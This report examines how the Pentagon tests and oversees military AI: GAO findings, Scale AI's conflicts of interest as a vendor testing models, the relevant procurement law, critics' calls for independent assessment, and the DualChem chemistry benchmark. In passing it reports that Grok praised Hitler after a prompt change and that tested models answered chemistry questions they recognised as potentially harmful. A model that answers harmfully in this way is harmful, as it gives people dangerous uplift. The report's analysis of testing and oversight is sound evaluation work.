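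The DoD council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the staff shortage, and the DoD agreed to both.

In 2025 Hegseth also cut the operational test office, whose help Task Force Lima had recommended. Congress has since required the defense secretary to send it a certification before eliminating certain cyber teams that support operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

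GAO also surveyed ten parts of the DoD in the summer of 2025 about one use of AI each. The uses ranged from recognizing targets to AI agents, so the answers are not only about language models. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that four respondents said none of their system's requirements matched the DoD's principles for responsible AI. Four had not identified any operational risks. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know whether there would be any. Scale's plan for the CDAO also had this kind of monitoring as its last step.

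Ten cases are too few to represent a department that had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and GAO warned against generalizing from them. An Air Force respondent said that vendors' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. A Marine Corps respondent said that the DoD's responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment.

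## Whether a private vendor should test military AI

The CDAO has vacancies and the operational test office has shrunk, so the DoD would struggle to test every new language model with its own staff. It will probably need outsiders to do part of the work. The dispute is over whether those outsiders should include a company like Scale, which sells data to the models' developers, sells AI products to the DoD, and is partly owned by Meta.

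### The case for hiring outsiders

In its 2023 statement on testing, Scale AI argued that government agencies would often need to hire an outside expert organization to keep up with innovation. Writing quality is partly subjective, so the best overall judgments still come from people who write well and know the field. Recruiting such people is part of Scale's business. A company that tests models for many customers can also give them work between Pentagon jobs, which a small government office cannot do.

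An outside tester also sees models from several developers. Attacks that work on one model sometimes work on others, so Scale proposed that a third party pool red-teaming results and alert every developer that took part.

By 2026 Scale's argument had shifted to who controls information about how dangerous AI models are. Anthropic had just given a small group of organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could write working hacking tools, and OpenAI had followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) objected that developers decide what to test and disclose, so the government depends on them to learn how dangerous their products are. Scale wanted outside evaluators to write and run the tests, and government agencies to choose the risks to study, supply experts and interpret the results. Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's policy work,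 said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government has to analyze the findings and make the policy decisions.

This division of labor still leaves the tester with a lot of influence. Officials can interpret an average score, but they may not notice if the test omits a task that one model does badly.

The argument also supports outside expertise in general more than it supports Scale. The company's own list of third parties includes universities, nonprofits and think tanks. Since December 2025, the law has expressly allowed the head of the operational test office to get help from federally funded research and development centers with planning tests and analyzing data, according to PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a copy of the statute. These centers work mainly for the government and do not sell language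 models. Scale would have to be faster or have better evaluators than these centers to justify its extra conflicts of interest.

### What Scale stands to gain

Scale advertised its ties to developers as a qualification. In the 2024 announcement, it named OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Cohere among the companies that trust it, and wrote of its "deep partnership with every major model builder". Those ties also give Scale a financial interest in the scores. A developer that did badly on its military tests might take its business elsewhere, but it might also buy more training data, which Scale sells. With so many developers as customers, Scale had no obvious reason in early 2024 to favor one of them.

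In June 2025, Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on AI at Meta. The deal gave Scale a financial tie to the developer of the Llama models that it doesn't have to competing developers. This is unlikely to have affected the original tests, because the deal came about four months after the one-year testing contract should have ended. The tie would matter if the DoD still used those tests or paid Scale to update them.

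Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale adapted for military and intelligence work, is a more direct problem. Scale announced it in November 2024, when the testing contract should still have been running. Scale was therefore preparing to offer the military its own model while it was supposed to be writing tests to determine which models suited the military. It is not publicly known whether the CDAO ever ran those tests on Defense Llama.

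Scale's other sales to the DoD have grown since. The five-year production agreement of September 2025 had an initial ceiling of $100 million, which rose to $500 million in May 2026. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* reported that the first project under the agreement was a $40.7 million commitment to provide AI-ready data. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) reported that any part of the DoD can order any Scale product under the agreement without a new competition, and that the CDAO pays part of the cost.

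The products include Donovan, an assistant for intelligence analysts and military operators, and the Scale GenAI Platform, which DoD staff can use to adapt, test and deploy models on classified networks. If an office used the platform to test a model that runs in Donovan, it would be using Scale's software to evaluate a Scale product. The $500 million is a limit on orders, not money Scale has received, but it gives the company far more to gain from selling AI to the DoD than it had in early 2024.

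These are reasons Scale might bias a test, not evidence that it did. Evidence could be a Llama model that scored much better on Scale's military questions than on similar questions from other testers, or test questions that closely matched data Scale had sold to one developer. The public record of the CDAO work contains no such evidence, but it also contains no scores, so it can't be used to rule out bias.

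Bias could also be unintentional. If the same people write training data for a developer and test questions for the DoD, that developer's model will have been trained on material similar to the test, even if the holdout questions are kept secret. An LLM grader could also bias the results by giving higher scores to one developer's style.

### What the law restricts

Federal law (10 U.S.C. § 4171) bars employees of the contractor for a major weapons program from helping conduct the operational test that the program must pass before full production. The ban does not apply to employees who would also help operate or support the system in combat.

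Another, broader clause in the section bars a contractor that has helped develop, produce or test a system for the DoD, or for another DoD contractor, from helping set the criteria for judging it in an operational test. This doesn't apply to a company whose only role was testing for the federal government. The head of the test office also may not hire a contractor that has worked on a system in these ways for advice on testing it, but can waive this rule by finding in writing that there are enough safeguards to keep the advice impartial. The DoD's inspector general reviews each waiver.

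Section 4171's limits almost certainly didn't apply to the 2024 contract. The law defines an operational test as a field test of weapons or equipment under realistic combat conditions, and putting written questions to a model on a server does not fit that definition. If the limits did cover language model benchmarks, Scale could not set the criteria for Defense Llama, and supplying training data for another contractor's model might also count as helping to develop it. Section 4171 could apply to a later field test of a weapon or command system that contained a language model. Using an other transaction agreement would probably not avoid it, because the main restrictions depend on the system and the test, not on the type of contract.

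Congress has since made the section less important for software. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces a provision that exempts software programs begun on or after 18 December 2025 from the initial operational test, so the ban on contractor employees conducting that test no longer affects them. In exchange, the government must own all the raw test data, and the operational test office gets unrestricted access to the data for programs it oversees. A similar rule for benchmarks would be useful, because officials who had every question and answer could grade a sample themselves.

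The federal purchasing rules come closer to Scale's situation. They cover organizational conflicts of interest, in which a contractor's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, lists three kinds that have emerged from case law. Each has a plausible equivalent here:

- unequal access to information, if testing competitors' models taught Scale something that helped it sell its own;
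- impaired objectivity, if Scale graded its own product or Meta's;
- biased ground rules, if Scale wrote tests that suited a model it planned to sell.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* warns that conflicts are more likely when a contractor performs technical evaluations. The contracting officer must look for conflicts early and deal with significant ones before signing. A company may not evaluate its own offer, or a competitor's, without safeguards to keep the evaluation objective. In one of the regulation's examples, if a company writes the performance criteria an agency will use to buy computer equipment, the agency should exclude that company from the first purchase that follows.

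If the CDAO meant to use Scale's benchmarks to choose which models to buy, an ordinary contract would have raised almost the same issue as that example. The case would be less clear if the tests were used only to advise offices on models they already had, though the officer would still have had to consider possible bias. The rules also allow the agency to waive any of these restrictions in writing. An officer who sees no substantive issue doesn't have to document that judgment, so there may be no record of it.

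The Department of Defense has stricter rules for major acquisition programs. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* generally bars a company from helping to build a weapon if it also provides the program's systems engineering and technical assistance, which can include developing test requirements. Benchmarks for general-purpose language models are unlikely to be part of such a program.

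The purchasing rules apply to procurement contracts, so they largely don't cover other transaction agreements. If the testing deal was one, which seems likely, the conflict rules did not automatically apply to it. The CDAO could have negotiated its own restrictions, but the terms aren't public. The same is true of the $500 million agreement.

The conflict-of-interest rules are also changing. A proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would have rewritten them and moved them to a different part of the regulation. The government then overhauled the whole regulation but left that rewrite for later policy, according to the Department of Commerce's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025). Since 17 February 2026, the DoD has used the overhauled version of the part that contains the conflict rules. Its supplement still cites several of these rules by their old section numbers, which suggests that they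 survive in some form.

### Khlaaf's demand for independence

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry, told DefenseScoop that independent assessment of companies' claims "has always been an existing core requirement" for military and safety-critical systems. Khlaaf was discussing the CDAO's July 2025 awards to four developers of leading models, not Scale's testing contract. Khlaaf said that the awards had moved much faster than normal testing and risk assessment would allow, and that public evaluation results suggested the models would fall short of the usual defense standards for critical work.

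Scale partly agrees, since it also objects to developers judging their own models. If Scale tested a model from Google or xAI, the test would be somewhat independent of the developer. It would be less independent for a Meta model and not independent at all for Defense Llama.

Under Khlaaf's standard, an independent assessment should also guarantee that no part of a system's pipeline is compromised, which a benchmark cannot do. Questions and answers show how a model behaves, but not where its training data came from or who could have tampered with it. Scale might have supplied some of that data, in which case it would be checking its own work. A full assessment would require access to the developer's records and an assessor who had no part in building the model.

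Khlaaf's example was Grok, which praised Adolf Hitler after xAI changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A test done before the change could have missed this, even if the tester were fully independent. The CDAO would need to test again after each change or monitor the model in use, as Scale's plan proposed.

Speed is a reasonable argument for testing some projects less. Khlaaf accepts that some experiments and research projects may not need formal testing, and a tool that drafts routine emails doesn't need the checks that a targeting system does. But the awards were meant for "critical national security challenges", so the exception would not cover all of them.

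### The proposal for Pentagon-led tests

A Federation of American Scientists memo, written by a fellow in its AI safety policy program, is more favorable to Scale. It describes the CDAO work as a promising pilot but recommends that the DoD design and lead its own benchmarking, while still working with industry. DoD staff know the classified threats and unusual conditions that an outside vendor is unlikely to reproduce fully. The memo also recommends that companies submit their products for benchmarking before the DoD awards a contract, so that buyers can use the scores in their decision.

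The memo's word "promising" should not count for much, because the memo gives no results from Scale's work and the word can only describe the idea. The memo's case for DoD leadership is stronger because it doesn't depend on Scale having done anything wrong. A model can write a fluent plan that ignores the rules of engagement for a particular operation, and a general-purpose tester may not know to check for this.

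The obvious difficulty is staffing. The memo requests another $10 million for testing and research, partly to recruit technical people, but it also estimates that benchmarking the most advanced models can cost millions. The money might pay for a small team and a few rounds of tests, but that would not replace a large group of outside evaluators.

In-house testers can have conflicts of interest too. Under the memo, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell would do the red teaming, but its job was to get generative AI into use quickly. The CDAO has also been ordered to deliver new models within 30 days of release. An office under that pressure may not welcome a bad score any more than a vendor would. The operational test office is better placed to test impartially because it is legally independent of the officials who buy systems, but it has fewer people than it used to.

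A workable compromise would have DoD experts choose the tasks, write some of the hidden questions and check a sample of the grades, while a contractor did most of the work. The CDAO plan already had DoD insiders writing prompts and reference answers. It is unclear whether anyone besides Scale would check the scores.

### How DualChem compares

Scale has since built a test with another part of the government, and much more is known about that one. On 28 October 2026 the company announced DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or harmful purposes. Its partner was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the recently renamed AI standards center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

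According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), chemistry experts wrote the 600 questions and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. The topics include molecular design, synthesis and purification. CAISSI and other government specialists helped define the scope and question categories. Fenkell told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject and that the test data was kept from the models.

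Scale tested more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Models often recognized that a question could have harmful uses but answered it anyway. Their ratings of each question's danger only weakly matched the experts' ratings.

Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% alone and 48% with help from a language model. This is an uplift study, the kind of test CSIS wanted the DoD to use. Participants with help did about as well as the average model by itself, so some may simply have passed on the model's answers. Even so, the result is a better measure of a model's practical effect than the model's solo score.

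DualChem avoids several of the objections to the CDAO contract. The government chose the subject and helped define the categories, which makes it harder for Scale to steer the test toward models it favors. The scores are published, so outsiders can compare the models, and a developer that thinks its score is wrong can say so in public. Buyers are also less likely to mistake the scores for a general endorsement, because the test covers one narrow danger.

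But Scale ran the tests and announced the results, and the models presumably included some from its customers. Government specialists can't tell whether the grading was fair just from helping to choose the categories. Neither Scale nor FedScoop mentions anyone repeating the tests independently. The questions are also secret, so outsiders can't check them for wrong answers as they did with Humanity's Last Exam.

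DualChem came from a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its private partner. CAISSI therefore paid Scale no fee, whatever the results, but Scale still has a commercial interest because it hopes for more work. Fenkell said the company could "easily go build this over and over again" for other subjects, and called the test a possible blueprint.

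DualChem also measures something different from what the CDAO wanted. A high score means a model knows useful chemistry, which may be a reason to restrict it. The score doesn't show whether the model can summarize an after-action report without leaving out the main finding. The DoD could copy the arrangement but would need its own questions.

Using more than one vendor would address some of the questions DualChem leaves open. In October 2025 the same standards center selected another company, Signature Science (2025), to develop benchmarks for the chemical and biological abilities and safety of leading models, for up to $3 million. If both companies tested the same models, the center could compare the rankings. A model that did well on Scale's test and badly on Signature Science's would deserve a closer look, though the two tests might measure different skills.
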